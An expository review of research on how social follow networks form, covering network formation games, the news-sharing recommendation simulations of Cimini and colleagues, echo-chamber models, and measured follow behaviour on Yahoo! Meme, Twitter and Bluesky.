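Fast convergence can be a bad sign, as a second version of the game shows. In this version, both sides pay for a link, and it carries information only if the speaker and the listener each build their half. Celis and Mousavifar prove that the process settles quickly, in an expected number of rounds that grows no faster than n⁶, whatever the distance limit. This happens because half a link is worthless, so if neither half exists, neither person will build one and no new relationship can begin. A population that starts without links stays that way, even if links cost almost nothing.

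In other games, the network never stops changing. Jackson describes four traders in two separate pairs, each trader with a payoff of 7. A trader from one pair links with a trader from the other, which raises both their payoffs to 8 and the total from 28 to 42. One of these two then drops their original partner, raising their own payoff from 8 to 11 but returning the total to 28. The other now gets 6, and cuts the new link to get 7, which lowers the total to 14. The two traders left without links pair up, and the cycle starts again. Each move benefits whoever makes it, and no network in this example is stable.

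### From nearly perfect to worthless

Celis and Mousavifar define the price of anarchy as the value of the worst stable network divided by the highest value any network can achieve, so 1 is ideal and 0 is as bad as possible. They report a price of anarchy of 0 and a price of stability, which is the same ratio for the best stable network, of 1.

Both figures hold when links are one-sided, distance is unlimited, and c is at least 1 but less than n − 1. In that range, as in Bala and Goyal's game, the empty network, worth 0, and the efficient ring, worth n(n − 1 − c), are both stable. With 1,000 users and a link cost of 2, the ring is worth 997,000. The 2015 version calls the price of anarchy "arbitrarily bad", which is the same finding with the ratio inverted.

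The guarantee depends heavily on the condition on c. With 1,000 users and a link cost of 0.99, even the worst stable network achieves 99.9% of the ring's value. At a cost of 1, the guaranteed share drops to zero, although the ring's value barely changes.

However, a ratio of 0 is an unlikely worst case. Bala and Goyal's simulations hardly ever ended without links. Jackson also describes a version of Watts's process in which people occasionally do the opposite of what they intend, so a few accidental links can get a group out of the empty network.

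### A fixed number of links

Attention limits how many accounts a person can usefully follow. *Bounded Budget Connection (BBC) Games* (Laoutaris, Poplawski and colleagues, 2008) therefore gives each user a budget of links instead of charging for each link. In the basic version, everyone has k links and tries to minimise the total distance to all other users, with a large penalty for each user they can't reach. If the links are follows, this means trying to get everyone's news with as little delay as possible. The simulation by Cimini and colleagues also fixes the number of followees, at ten, but its users look for people with similar tastes.

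The network no longer risks ending up empty, because users save nothing by leaving links unused. Stable networks exist for any number of users and any k, and users within each one fare similarly. In large populations, no user's total distance is more than about 2 + 1/k times any other user's.

Stable networks can still have very long distances between users. Laoutaris and colleagues put the worst stable network's total distance in the numerator of the price of anarchy, so here a higher value is worse. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, apart from logarithmic factors. For n users with k links each, the average distance is on the order of log n to base k in the best stable networks and at least on the order of √(n/k) in the worst. For a million users with ten links each, these expressions equal 6 and about 316. The true distances differ from them by constant factors,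 but the gap is clearly large.

The slow networks are made of trees with long tails. Each tree starts with a root account that follows k others, each of which follows k more, and so on down. Each account in the bottom row leads to a chain in which every account follows the next. Accounts in the chain use their remaining links to follow roots. No account can do better by changing only its own links. Roots are already the best accounts to follow, and an account that stopped following the next one in its chain would lose its only path to that account, because nobody else follows it. Shortening the chains would require several accounts to change their links together.

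If users care about different people, there may be no stable network. Laoutaris and colleagues construct a case with eleven users and one link each. Two of the users in effect play matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to change. Deciding whether a given set of preferences allows a stable network is NP-hard. A stable network always exists, however, if users can divide a link into fractions, for example by reading one account a third of the time and another the rest.

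Even when everyone has the same budget and preferences, repeated best responses can cycle forever. But if n users take turns in a suitable order, then within n² steps they reach a network in which everyone can hear everyone, whatever network they start from. This result does not establish whether their links will then stop changing, or how many reposts news will have to pass through if they do.

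## The 2012 news-sharing model: local search compared with global search

The claim that local search can do as well as global search comes from a news-sharing simulation that Cimini and colleagues published in *Physical Review E* in 2012. Its users want news that suits their tastes and pass on only what they like. Cimini and colleagues conclude that local rules lead to "globally optimal" networks. They mean that users approve of about as much of what they read, and follow people about as similar to themselves, as they would if a computer searched the whole population for each user's best match.

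### From tastes to links

Each user has six of 14 possible interests, and the simulation contains one user for each of the 3,003 possible combinations. An item has the same six interests as the person who posts it, and a reader likes it if they share at least three of them. If Alice cares about birds, chess, jazz, cycling, cooking and history, Bob likes everything she posts as long as he cares about at least three of these.

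In each step of the simulation, a user has a 5% chance of being active. An active user reads the top three unread items in their feed, rates each one as liked or disliked, and has a 2% chance of posting something new. Liked items go on to the user's followers, while disliked items can spread only through other users.

The system has no access to anyone's list of interests, so it estimates similarity from ratings. If two users have both rated N items and agreed on A of them, their similarity is

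s = (A/N)(1 − 1/√N)

The second factor favours pairs with more ratings in common. Two users who agreed on all 4 items they both rated have a similarity of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while two who agreed on 12 of 16 have 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. *Adaptive model for recommendation of news* (Medo, Zhang and Zhou, 2009) introduced this correction because pairs with few ratings in common are the most likely to agree perfectly by chance. Pairs with at most one shared rating get a similarity of 0.001.

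An item's position in a user's feed depends on its recommendation score. The system adds up the user's similarity to each followee who liked the item, then multiplies the sum by 0.9 for every step since the item was posted. Suppose two of Alice's followees, with similarities to her of 0.5 and 0.56, liked an item that is five steps old. Its score is 1.06 × 0.59 = 0.63, so it ranks above a brand-new item that only the second followee liked, which scores 0.56.

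Every ten steps, the system replaces the least similar of each user's ten followees if a candidate is more similar. Cimini and colleagues present this as a way for an automated system to guide people's choices, and say they are not trying to reproduce how a real network grows. A person can browse a followee's list of followees, but can't easily compare rating histories with everyone on it.

### Candidate pools and random picks

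The rules draw the candidate from different pools. The first pool is the user's followers. If Bob values Alice's posts, the two probably share interests, so Alice may well like his. The second is the followees of the user's followees. If Alice follows Bob, some of the posts she likes in his feed came from people he follows. The third combines these two. A user has ten followers on average and at most 100 followees of followees, so the combined pool usually holds no more than about 110 people, less than 4% of the population. A wider pool adds everyone else within two links in any direction. Under global search, the candidate is the most similar user in the whole network.

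A purely local search can get stuck, because a user stops switching when nobody in the pool is more similar than the current followees, even if much better matches exist elsewhere. Medo and colleagues saw this with a rule that took candidates from the followees of each user's most similar followee. It improved the network slightly faster than random picks at first, but ended up much further from the best assignment.

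Cimini, Medo and colleagues (2010) found in *Heterogeneity, quality, and reputation in an adaptive recommendation model* that the full followees-of-followees search also got stuck. To remedy this, they picked the candidate at random from the whole population 10% of the time. Local search makes quick progress early on, but random picks are more useful near the end, when a user's few remaining better matches may be anywhere. A 10% share gave a fast start without making the final stage too slow.

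All the local rules in the 2012 paper include these random picks, so its result applies to local search with occasional chance encounters. The earlier failures suggest that local search alone would do worse.

### How close local search comes

Cimini and colleagues use taste distance to measure how well the network has adapted. This is the number of the 14 possible interests that only one of two people has, averaged over all pairs of user and followee. The closest possible followee differs from the user by one swapped interest, which gives a distance of 2. Each user has 48 possible followees at that distance, because any of the user's six interests can be swapped for any of the other eight. A followee chosen at random would be at a distance of about 6.9 on average.

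The table gives the results once the network has settled. The last two columns show the percentage of users who receive an item, first for those who would like it and then for those who wouldn't.

| Source of candidates | Share of read items that users like | Taste distance | Interested users who receive an item | Uninterested users who receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 0.739 | 2.86 | 32% | 18% |
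| Followers | 0.670 | 3.85 | 28% | 19% |
| Followees of followees | 0.735 | 2.54 | 4% | 4% |
| Followers and followees of followees | 0.866 | 2.43 | 7% | 3% |
| Followers and everyone two links away | 0.870 | 2.35 | 10% | 4% |
| Everyone (global search) | 0.870 | 2.35 | 10% | 4% |

Local search with the combined pool nearly matches global search. Approval is 0.866 against 0.870, and taste distance is 2.43 against 2.35. At a distance of 2.43, at least 78% of followees are near-twins. Users would like about 53% of items chosen at random, so both methods improve approval substantially. Cimini and colleagues found the same close match with 43,758 users.

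Including followers among the candidates makes a surprising difference. When the candidates are only followees of followees, approval is 0.735, no better than with random candidates, even though users follow people closer to their own taste.

Global search is a weaker standard than its name suggests because it is still a greedy rule and doesn't optimize the network for the whole population. When local search matches it, users lose little by looking only nearby for people like themselves. That result doesn't show whether the resulting network spreads information well.

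Cimini and colleagues also point out that their network resembles real ones. On Delicious, Flickr, LiveJournal, YouTube and FriendFeed, between 21% and 79% of links were mutual, and clustering, the share of possible triangles among a user's contacts that exist, ranged from 0.08 to 0.26. Local search with the combined pool gives 61% mutual links and clustering of 0.25. But global search, which ignores who is nearby, gives 63% and 0.24, so the resemblance is poor evidence that real people search locally. Similarity may explain much of the resemblance. The formula gives Alice and Bob the same score for each other, so if he is one of her best matches, she is likely to be one of his.

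### Who receives an item

An item appeals to 1,589 of the 3,003 users, including the person who posts it. It reaches 7% of those 1,589 (about 111 people) under local search with the combined pool, and 32% (about 508) under random rewiring. Recall in the "optimal" local-search network is therefore less than a quarter of recall under random rewiring.

Cimini and colleagues attribute this to clustering. Suppose Alice has ten followers, each with ten followers of their own. If these groups don't overlap, two rounds of sharing can reach 110 people. If half of each follower's followers already follow Alice, the same two rounds reach at most 60. In a tightly clustered network, an item has few ways out of the group where it started, and its score falls by 10% per step while it circulates there.

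Sorting by taste has a similar effect. If everyone followed only near-twins, each link would connect two people who differ in just one interest. Of the 1,589 people who would like Alice's item, 1,120 share exactly three interests with her, so they would be at least three links away. Only 48 share five of her interests, and they would be the nearest to her.

Cimini and colleagues accept this loss because they prioritize avoiding unwanted items. In the local network, each item does reach fewer people who would dislike it, about 42 of 1,414 compared with 255 under random rewiring. Random rewiring brings an item to about 397 more people who would like it and 212 more who wouldn't. If deliveries are the measure, the local network is better only if an unwanted item does nearly twice as much harm as a wanted item does good.

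People's limited reading time is a better argument for the local network. An active user reads three items and posts 0.02 items on average, so the average item gets 3/0.02 = 150 readers under any rule, as long as feeds don't run out of items. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive social recommendation in a multiple category landscape*, measured about 148 readers per item in a version with the same reading and posting rates. But random rewiring delivers each item to about 763 people, about four-fifths of whom don't read it, so the percentages in the table must count deliveries, not reads.

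The ranking reverses if we count only people who read an item and like it. Local search gives about 130 such readers per item (0.866 × 150), and random rewiring gives about 111 (0.739 × 150). The larger coverage under random rewiring consists mostly of items far down the feed. That coverage would still matter if users could search their feeds or if the system moved urgent items to the top.

The 7% also depends on how demanding users are. *The Role of Taste Affinity in Agent-Based Models for Social Recommendation* (Cimini, Zeng and colleagues, 2013) required an overlap of four interests instead of three, and changed a few minor settings. Only 469 people would then like a given item, and the combined local search reached 37% of them, or about 173. But fewer than half of all deliveries went to people who would like the item. The paper doesn't report results for random rewiring at this threshold,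 so we can't tell how much of the gap in coverage would remain.

In the 2012 simulations, approval under local search was highest when each user followed about ten others. With fewer followees, items hardly reach the people who would like them, while with many more, items spread widely but users receive too much that they dislike.

### How large audiences form

None of these rules selects for reach, in the sense of either access or audience. In the 2012 simulation, every user also has the same number of interests and near-twins, so nobody has a built-in advantage. Cimini and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid systematically favoring special users.

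When users differ, some attract large audiences even if everyone searches for followees at random. Zhou, Medo and colleagues (2011), in *Emergence of scale-free leadership structure in social recommender systems*, let users vary in how many attributes of an item they care about and in how consistently they judge. Each user periodically drops the followee whose items they like least often and picks a replacement at random. After a million steps, the number of accounts with k followers was roughly proportional to k^−1.63, so accounts with ten times as many followers were about 43 times rarer.

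Zhou and colleagues call the mechanism "good get richer". In their model, each attribute can make an item better or worse. Someone who cares about many attributes approves mainly of items that are good in many respects, which most other people like too. Such a person therefore keeps followers with quite different tastes if their judgement is also consistent, but neither trait is enough alone. These large audiences seem to help everyone, since good items spread further. The average quality of the items people evaluated rose from zero to about 0.27, a level that fewer than 1% of all items exceeded.

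Real follower counts have a similar shape. Zhou and colleagues estimated exponents of 1.78 for Flickr, 1.88 for Twitter, 2.13 for YouTube and 2.82 for Delicious. But preferential attachment can also produce such distributions, and Zhou and colleagues accept that network structure alone can't show whether popular accounts are good ones. Judging that would require separate information about the accounts.

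Users can also become popular just by being very active, and this may harm the network. In the 2010 paper, Cimini and colleagues let some users read and post far more often than others, and added random errors of varying size to people's ratings. Very active users have rated items in common with almost everyone, so the system finds their similarities first, and those who also rate accurately become hubs. Two very similar users who follow different hubs then rarely rate the same items, so the system may never discover how similar they are. The network stops improving well short of the best assignment. These simulations searched among followees of followees and 10% random picks, but not among followers, whose inclusion made a large difference in the 2012 model. Still, the results cast doubt on whether local search would match global search among users who differ as much as real ones do.

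In the model of Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, active users had an early advantage that later disappeared. A likely reason is that every follower in this model rates every item that arrives, so a good match can't go undetected for lack of shared ratings.

Chen and colleagues show that matching tastes as closely as possible can leave most people without an audience. Users in their model follow between one and four broad categories, such as music or science, and have particular tastes within each. When Chen and colleagues used everyone's true tastes to build the network with the lowest taste distance, users liked 65.5% of what they read, compared with 45.3% under the original similarity formula. But 58.7% of users had no followers. People with many interests are poor choices to follow by this measure, because they pass on things that a given follower doesn't care about. Nobody receives what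 users without followers post or recommend, and neither approval nor taste distance measures this loss.

### Careless and dishonest ratings

The 2012 results assume that users rate every item exactly according to their tastes. When Medo and colleagues added random errors to the ratings, users were matched with followees whose tastes were much less similar to their own, and the excess over the minimum taste distance grew more than tenfold. Approval, however, fell by less than 20%.

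Some forms of cheating also fail. Users who rate at random, or who like or dislike everything, have low similarity to normal users and soon lose them as followers. A single piece of spam goes only to the spammer's followers and stops spreading when they dislike it.

A cleverer spammer rates other people's items honestly and posts junk. In the settings that the 2010 paper uses for this problem, an active user rates ten items and has a 10% chance of posting one. Users' own posts therefore make up only about 1% of their record, so posting junk hardly lowers a spammer's similarity to others. In the original model, the quality of what people post has no effect on how many followers they have.

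Cimini and colleagues fix this with a reputation score, which is the average share of all users who liked the items a person posted, adjusted downwards for people who have posted little. The strength of a link becomes

s′ = m·s + (1 − m)·r

where s is similarity, r is the followee's reputation and m sets the balance between them. When m is 0.7 or lower, people who post poor items can lose all their followers. Approval stays almost constant as m falls from 1 to 0.7 and drops below that, because recommendations become less personal. A value near 0.7 therefore deals with the spammers at little cost. But reputation depends on reactions from the whole network, so the system is no longer relying on local information alone.

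### When opinions change with exposure

The model also assumes that tastes never change. In the 2013 paper, Cimini and colleagues justify this by assuming that preferences change much more slowly than links do. That is plausible for an interest in chess, but less so for political opinions.

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2021) simulates a network in which links and opinions change together. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1 and sees the ten most recent messages from the users they follow. Messages within 0.4 of the user's opinion count as agreeable. The user's opinion moves part of the way towards the average of the agreeable messages, and the others have no effect.

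Suppose Dana's opinion is 0.1 and her screen shows messages at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6. The first two are agreeable and average 0.25 above her opinion. If the strength of influence is 0.5, she moves to 0.225. She may then repost one of the agreeable messages or write a new one, and she may also unfollow whoever sent her the message at −0.6. Depending on which of the simulation's three rules applies, she replaces that person with a random user, the original author of something a followee reposted, or someone who recently posted an agreeable message.

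With a tolerance of 0.4, the population typically splits into two groups with no links between them and similar opinions within each. All three replacement rules lead to much the same result, because selective unfollowing is enough to separate the groups even when the new followee is chosen at random. Recommending people who post agreeable messages makes the split happen more than twice as fast. Following accounts whose posts were reposted roughly doubles the number of closed triangles compared with random choice, and produces the accounts with the most followers. If the tolerance is high enough, the population forms a single group instead.

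Influence and unfollowing strengthen each other, so separation is about ten times as fast when both are fairly strong as when either is weak. Influence alone may separate opinions after a long time, but it leaves the links unchanged. The model of Cimini and colleagues is closer to the case of unfollowing alone, in which opinions stay fixed while like-minded users gradually find each other.

Approval is a poor guide to the quality of such a network. Once the groups have separated, people agree with every message they see, so an approval score based on agreement would be perfect. If tastes are fixed, rising approval means that people have found sources that suit them. If opinions can change, it may also mean that people have come to agree with the sources they happened to have. Approval does not measure whether the beliefs are true in either case, and Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments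 in which exchanging information within like-minded groups made people more accurate.

The evidence that real networks work this way is limited. Sasahara and colleagues compared their model with a network of 18,470 Twitter users who retweeted each other before the 2010 US midterm elections. They adjusted the model's strength of influence and tolerance to fit the data, and stopped the simulation when its two groups were as separate as the real ones. The share of closed triangles was then also similar, and differences of opinion were small within groups and large between them. But if the simulation had continued, its groups would have lost all contact, whereas the real groups still had some links. The fitted version also used random replacement, which can't produce accounts as popular as the real ones.

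They also observed 16,317 Twitter users in April and May 2020 and found that about 18.5% were following fewer accounts over time. The share who unfollowed someone must be higher, since many people also add accounts. These counts don't show whether people unfollowed because of disagreement.

Sasahara and colleagues suggest that platforms should either discourage triadic closure when they recommend accounts, or select friends of friends for diversity of opinion. The first suggestion conflicts with the best local rule in the 2012 paper, which relies heavily on followees of followees. The second is compatible with local search, and Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea using diversity of topics instead of opinions. They started with a similarity score that rises when a followee passes on what the user likes and falls when the followee passes on what the user dislikes. They then lowered the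 score of followees who resembled the user's other followees. Approval fell only from 54.5% to 53.8%, while a measure of how evenly people's reading covered their favourite categories tripled.

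## Measured follow networks: Yahoo! Meme and Twitter

In the news-sharing models, simulated users follow whatever rule a researcher gives them. With records from real services, researchers can estimate which rules people use and whether other choices would have served them better. Two such studies seem to disagree because they measure different things. Weng and colleagues measured how much traffic a link carries. They found that users of Yahoo! Meme, a service similar to Twitter, often followed the sources of reposts they had seen, and concluded that this made the network more efficient. Babaei and colleagues measured how many accounts and posts a Twitter user needs to get a fixed set of items, and how quickly the items arrive. They found that most users could have received the same information from fewer accounts or in fewer posts.

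### Following the source of a repost

Yahoo! Meme ran from 2009 to 2012. Weng and colleagues had a complete record of its follows and messages from April 2009 to March 2010. By the end of that period, 128,199 users had formed about 3.5 million links.

Suppose Charlie posts a message, Bob reposts it, Dana reposts it from Bob, and Alice sees it because she follows Dana. Alice can then follow Charlie (the original poster) or Bob (two steps back along the route). Either link would be a traffic-based shortcut because it would bypass at least one account that passed the message on. If Dana had reposted the message directly from Charlie, Charlie would be both the original poster and the account two steps back.

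Of all links, 84.8% closed a triangle, 21.5% went to intermediate reposters and 19.5% went to original posters. These groups overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Almost every link to an intermediate reposter also closed a triangle, because users usually follow the people they repost from. The exceptions make up 0.03% of all links. Traffic therefore mostly helped users choose among the followees of their followees. It seldom led them to anyone more distant, because only an original poster at the end of a long chain would be further away, and most chains were short.

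Users preferred sources they had seen often. Weng and colleagues ranked the reposters and original posters available to each user by how many of their messages the user had already seen. Users mostly chose accounts near the top of this ranking.

The researchers fitted a mixed rule to the data to estimate how much each habit contributes. In the best fit, users follow a random followee of a followee (triadic closure) 71% of the time, take a traffic-based shortcut 12% of the time and otherwise pick someone at random. The 12% is lower than the raw shares because triadic closure can also explain most of the shortcuts. Adding traffic improves the fit only a little, since triadic closure and random choice together achieve about 95% of the full rule's improvement over random choice alone.

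Among the 45,708 users with at least 20 followees, about 10% belonged to a group that took shortcuts roughly half the time, while 79% took them 1% of the time or less. Users in the first group followed more people, had more followers and had more of their messages reposted than the users who relied on triadic closure.

Behaviour also differed with the number of accounts a user already followed. Triadic closure was the dominant habit below about 75, while traffic mattered more above that. Weng and colleagues explain that new users see few messages and rely on the people around them, whereas users who follow many accounts see enough traffic to choose sources from it. But the comparison is with random choice, and someone who follows hundreds of accounts has much of the network two steps away, so even a random pick would often close a triangle and triadic closure stands out less. The people who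 end up following hundreds of accounts may also have been different from the start, since the researchers found much the same user groups when they analysed only each person's first 20 or 50 links.

### The same habits on Twitter and Bluesky

Twitter users behaved similarly. Myers and Leskovec (2014), in *The Bursty Dynamics of the Twitter Information Network*, tracked 13.1 million users in November 2011. About 21% of new follows came from people who had recently seen a retweet of the account they followed. Just before a new follow, the shortest path between the two users averaged 2.036 links. The minimum for users who aren't yet linked is two, so at most 3.6% of these follows went to accounts more than two links away.

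Those users made 112.3 million new links that month and removed 39.2 million. Models in which users can only swap links therefore leave out the important fact that people keep adding followees.

A user who follows an account after seeing a retweet of its tweets might have found the account anyway. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics in social networks*, Antoniades and Dovrolis compared users in the same network position: they followed one of an account's followers but not the account itself. Those who had just received a retweet of one of the account's tweets were 100 to 1,000 times more likely to follow it within a given period than those who hadn't. Network position therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the comparison doesn't prove that the retweets caused the follows.

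Repeated retweets raised the chance further, up to a limit. According to Antoniades and Dovrolis's fitted model, about 16 in a million people follow an account within a day of receiving one retweet of its posts. The figure rises to about 51 after five retweets and never exceeds 70. If the account already follows the recipient, the figure after a single retweet is about 1,000 in a million. Real users therefore find sources among their own followers as well as among followees of followees, the two groups that the best local rule in the news-sharing simulation combines.

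Counting triangles can exaggerate triadic closure, because some would form by chance. If Alice follows both Charlie and Bob, and Bob follows Charlie, then Alice's link to Charlie closed the triangle only if it came last. That would happen a third of the time if the three links formed in random order. If Alice follows ten of Charlie's followers, the chance under random order that at least one of them already provided a route to him rises to 73%. Romero and Kleinberg (2010) compared closure on Twitter with this random baseline in *The Directed Closure Process in Hybrid Social-Information Networks*, using accounts with 10,000 to 50,000 followers. Closure was more common than the baseline when a user followed only a few of the account's other followers, and about as common when the user followed many.

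Some of these accounts gained a clear majority of their followers through closure and others a much smaller share, and this share depended little on how many followers they had. Romero and Kleinberg produced substantial closure in a simulation where nobody copies links but people mostly link within their own community. Frequent triadic closure is therefore weak evidence that people browse each other's follow lists. People with common interests may just be finding the same accounts.

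More recent data from Bluesky, a service similar to Twitter, also show that distance matters. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, studied 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from February to September 2023, when the default feed showed posts from followed accounts in order of time. They looked at first contacts with accounts that the user didn't follow and that no followee had relayed. Users followed the account within 30 days in 11.9% of cases if it was two steps away, compared with 3.3% if it was farther away. The farther accounts made up about 40% of these first contacts, so about 84% of the resulting follows went to accounts that had been two steps away.

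### Traffic per link and the whole network

Weng and colleagues found that links to intermediate reposters and original posters carried more traffic than triadic-closure links, measured by either the posts followers saw or the posts they reposted.

Part of this difference is unsurprising, because users tend to follow accounts whose posts they have seen often, and those accounts are likely to post a lot. The number of reposts is better evidence because it includes only posts the follower chose to pass on.

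Neither count shows whether Alice would have received the posts anyway. Suppose Charlie posts ten times a day and Bob, whom Alice follows, reposts six of them. If Alice follows Charlie, she gets only four posts a day that she wasn't already getting. Following Frank, who posts five times a day and whose posts never reach her otherwise, would bring her five. Charlie's link scores twice as high as Frank's even though it brings her fewer new posts. Some duplication is almost inevitable because users find shortcuts through reposts. The shortcut does bring Alice Charlie's posts sooner, which may be worth the extra traffic if they are urgent.

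More traffic on one link can also reduce the attention that other links get. Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014), in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*, studied Twitter from July to September 2009. The chance that a user would retweet a given tweet was roughly constant among people who received up to about 30 tweets an hour. Above that, it fell as the hourly rate to the power −0.65. Someone who received 60 tweets an hour was therefore about 36% less likely to retweet a given tweet than someone who received 30, and retweeted only about 27% more in total.

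To find out whether shortcuts help the whole network, researchers would have to compare how many people receive posts, and how soon, with and without the shortcuts. *COEVOLVE* (2015), a statistical model in which retweets lead to new follows, reproduces one possible benefit, which is that the network's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between users) shrinks over time. But shorter routes require more links, which take up users' attention.

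Antoniades and Dovrolis work out that if people kept adding such shortcuts to a ring, each account would eventually follow all the others. The earlier ring of ten accounts would move away from Bala and Goyal's optimum, as its links would increase from 10 to 90 and its net value would fall from 95 to 55. But its average delay would also fall, from four days to zero.

Twitter has the loops this process needs. In 2010 samples of 1,000 to a million users, more than 90% belonged to one group whose members could all reach one another through follow links. Antoniades and Dovrolis add that very large groups would take a long time to become fully connected, and that nobody can usefully follow thousands of accounts.

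### How few accounts would be enough

Babaei and colleagues look for ways a user could get the same information from fewer accounts (link efficiency), in fewer posts (in-flow efficiency) or with less delay (delay efficiency).

Suppose Alice follows Bob, Cora, Dev and Emil, and receives six hashtags from them in a week. She could also follow Fay or Gus.

| Account | Hashtags posted | Posts in the week | Delay after first appearance |
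|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (followed) | 1, 2 | 10 | 1 day |
| Cora (followed) | 2, 3 | 15 | 1 day |
| Dev (followed) | 3, 4 | 10 | 1 day |
| Emil (followed) | 5, 6 | 15 | none |
| Fay | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60 | none |
| Gus | 5, 6 | 5 | 3 days |

Choosing accounts that together supply every item is a set-cover problem. No single account has all six hashtags, but Fay and Emil together do, so two accounts are enough. To minimise the number of posts, Alice would instead follow Bob, Dev and Gus, who cover all six hashtags in 25 posts.

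| Accounts followed | Link efficiency | In-flow efficiency | Delay efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, Cora, Dev, Emil (now) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 25/50 = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fay, Emil | 2/2 = 1 | 25/75 = 0.33 | 1 |
| Bob, Dev, Gus | 2/3 = 0.67 | 25/25 = 1 | 0.38 |

Fay and Emil are the quickest sources but send the most posts. Alice could also improve her network without finding anyone new to follow. She also gets all of Cora's hashtags through Bob and Dev, with no extra delay, so she could unfollow Cora and receive 15 fewer posts.

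Finding the smallest set is NP-hard and there are thousands of candidates, so Babaei and colleagues use a greedy method. At each step it adds the account that supplies the most missing items or, when minimizing in-flow, the one that sends the fewest posts per missing item. The resulting set may be larger than the minimum, so users' actual link and in-flow efficiency may be lower than the study reports, but not higher.

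The data cover the first week of July 2009, when 395,093 active users posted about 78 million tweets. The researchers drew 10,000 of these users at random and analysed those with at least 20 followees. Twitter had no personalised suggestions at the time, so these networks reflect people's own choices better than later ones would. The researchers tracked hashtags, web addresses, YouTube videos and news domains (the websites of news outlets).

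Most users fell well below the optimum for most kinds of item, but the gap varied. *On the Users' Efficiency in the Twitter Information Network* (Babaei, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same week, found that 64% of users had a link efficiency above 0.75 for hashtags, compared with 6% for websites. Efficiency fell as people followed more accounts, but the average never dropped below 0.3, so even users who followed very many accounts typically followed no more than about three times as many as they needed.

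Users must follow many of the accounts in the smallest set just to get rare items. For three users whom the researchers examined closely, the first quarter of the accounts in that set supplied 65% of the items, and the last quarter supplied only 10%. Someone willing to miss the rarest tenth of items could therefore drop a quarter of the set. Rare items also limit how inefficient a user can appear, because if only one account posts an item, every possible set must include that account.

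Babaei and colleagues also tried to reduce volume and delay together, using a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best set of accounts. It scores each account by multiplying its number of posts by the square root of its average delay, then dividing by the number of missing items the account would supply. The account with the lowest score is chosen. An account with 40 posts, a one-day delay and four missing items scores 10. One with 20 posts, a nine-day delay and four missing items scores 15, so the first account is chosen even though it posts more. The table shows how many times higher the average efficiency was with the new sets.

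| Kind of item | In-flow efficiency | Delay efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| News domains | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Hashtags | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Web addresses | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| YouTube videos | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The figure of 7.4 for news domains is less impressive than it looks, because once a user has seen one link to a newspaper, every later link to that paper counts as a repeat, even if it leads to a different article. More than 85% of users received fewer distinct news domains than they had followees, so they could have raised their scores just by dropping some followees. For web addresses, which distinguish one article from another, in-flow efficiency was only 1.3 times higher. That figure is probably a better guide to how much volume a reader could cut without losing anything of value.

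All these gains also depend on hindsight, because the method picks accounts after the week is over, when it is clear who posted what. Alice has to choose before the posts appear, and the ideal accounts one week may be a poor choice the next. Real users therefore fall short of the optimum partly because they lack information that no one could have had when choosing.

Redundancy also occurs outside Twitter. *Beyond the Coverage of Information Spreading* (2019) traced 50 trending topics through Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, and found that repeat exposure rose sharply with the number of accounts a user followed.

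### Why efficient sources are hard to find

Efficient followees rarely follow one another. Among the accounts that Twitter users actually followed, typically 15% to 30% of the possible pairs had a link. Babaei and colleagues found that the share was close to zero in the efficient sets. The difference remained very large between sets of the same size, so the number of followees doesn't explain it.

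This pattern makes sense given how the method chooses accounts. People who follow each other often have similar interests and repost each other's messages, so they post many of the same items. Once the method has chosen one of them, adding another brings in few new items.

But triadic closure depends on the links that are missing here. If Alice follows Fay and Fay doesn't follow Emil, Alice won't find Emil on Fay's list. Babaei and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between efficiency and discoverability. It is hard to find the accounts that would complete an efficient set through the accounts already in it, and those that are easy to find tend to repeat what the user already receives.

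The evidence for this trade-off is indirect, because a user can find an efficient account through an inefficient one. For example, Alice might see Fay on Bob's list, follow her and then drop Bob. Low clustering within the efficient set doesn't rule this out. Still, users already followed more of their efficient set when its members were more closely linked, as one would expect if difficulty finding accounts were holding them back.

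Users cannot find some accounts by browsing lists of followees. *A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky's follow network, contains 36.4 million accounts, of which 13.6 million (37%) have no followers. Like Eva in the earlier example, these accounts appear on nobody's list of followees. Many may not be worth following, but a local rule cannot find the ones that are.

Followees with few links to one another also bring more varied topics. Kang and Lerman (2015), in *User Effort and Network Structure Mediate Access to Information in Networks*, used Twitter data from 2014 to compare the topics that each user's followees posted about. Among the least active quarter of users, the correlation between having loosely connected followees and receiving diverse topics was 0.92. Among the most active quarter it was 0.32, because these users received fairly diverse topics wherever they were in the network.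 Kang and Lerman suggest that active users choose their followees more carefully and may drop those who repeat what others post.

Followees were most closely linked for users who followed about 100 accounts, and less so beyond that. This is close to the 75 followees at which behaviour changed on Yahoo! Meme. It is consistent with people first building a group around themselves and later adding sources from elsewhere. However, Kang and Lerman compared different users rather than tracking the same ones over time.

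A widely shared post can help people find an account outside their usual circle, but mostly one that suits their existing interests. Myers and Leskovec examined 2.1 million cases in which a surge of retweets came just before a surge of new followers. During these surges, the number of unconnected groups among an account's followers rose about 17 times faster than usual. Yet the people who came through retweets wrote tweets that were 77% more similar to the account's own than those of new followers who hadn't seen a retweet. In the following days, the account's followers also began to follow one another, so a new circle started to form around it.

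### When a repeat is useful

Cimini and colleagues counted a cluster of similar followees as a success in their news-sharing simulation, while Babaei and colleagues counted it as a source of waste on Twitter. The level of clustering was about the same, at 0.25 under the simulation's best local rule and typically 0.15 to 0.30 among the followees of real users. The two studies differ mainly in how they treat repeats. In the simulation, an item moves up the feed when more followees like it, whereas Babaei and colleagues count every further copy as a post the user didn't need.

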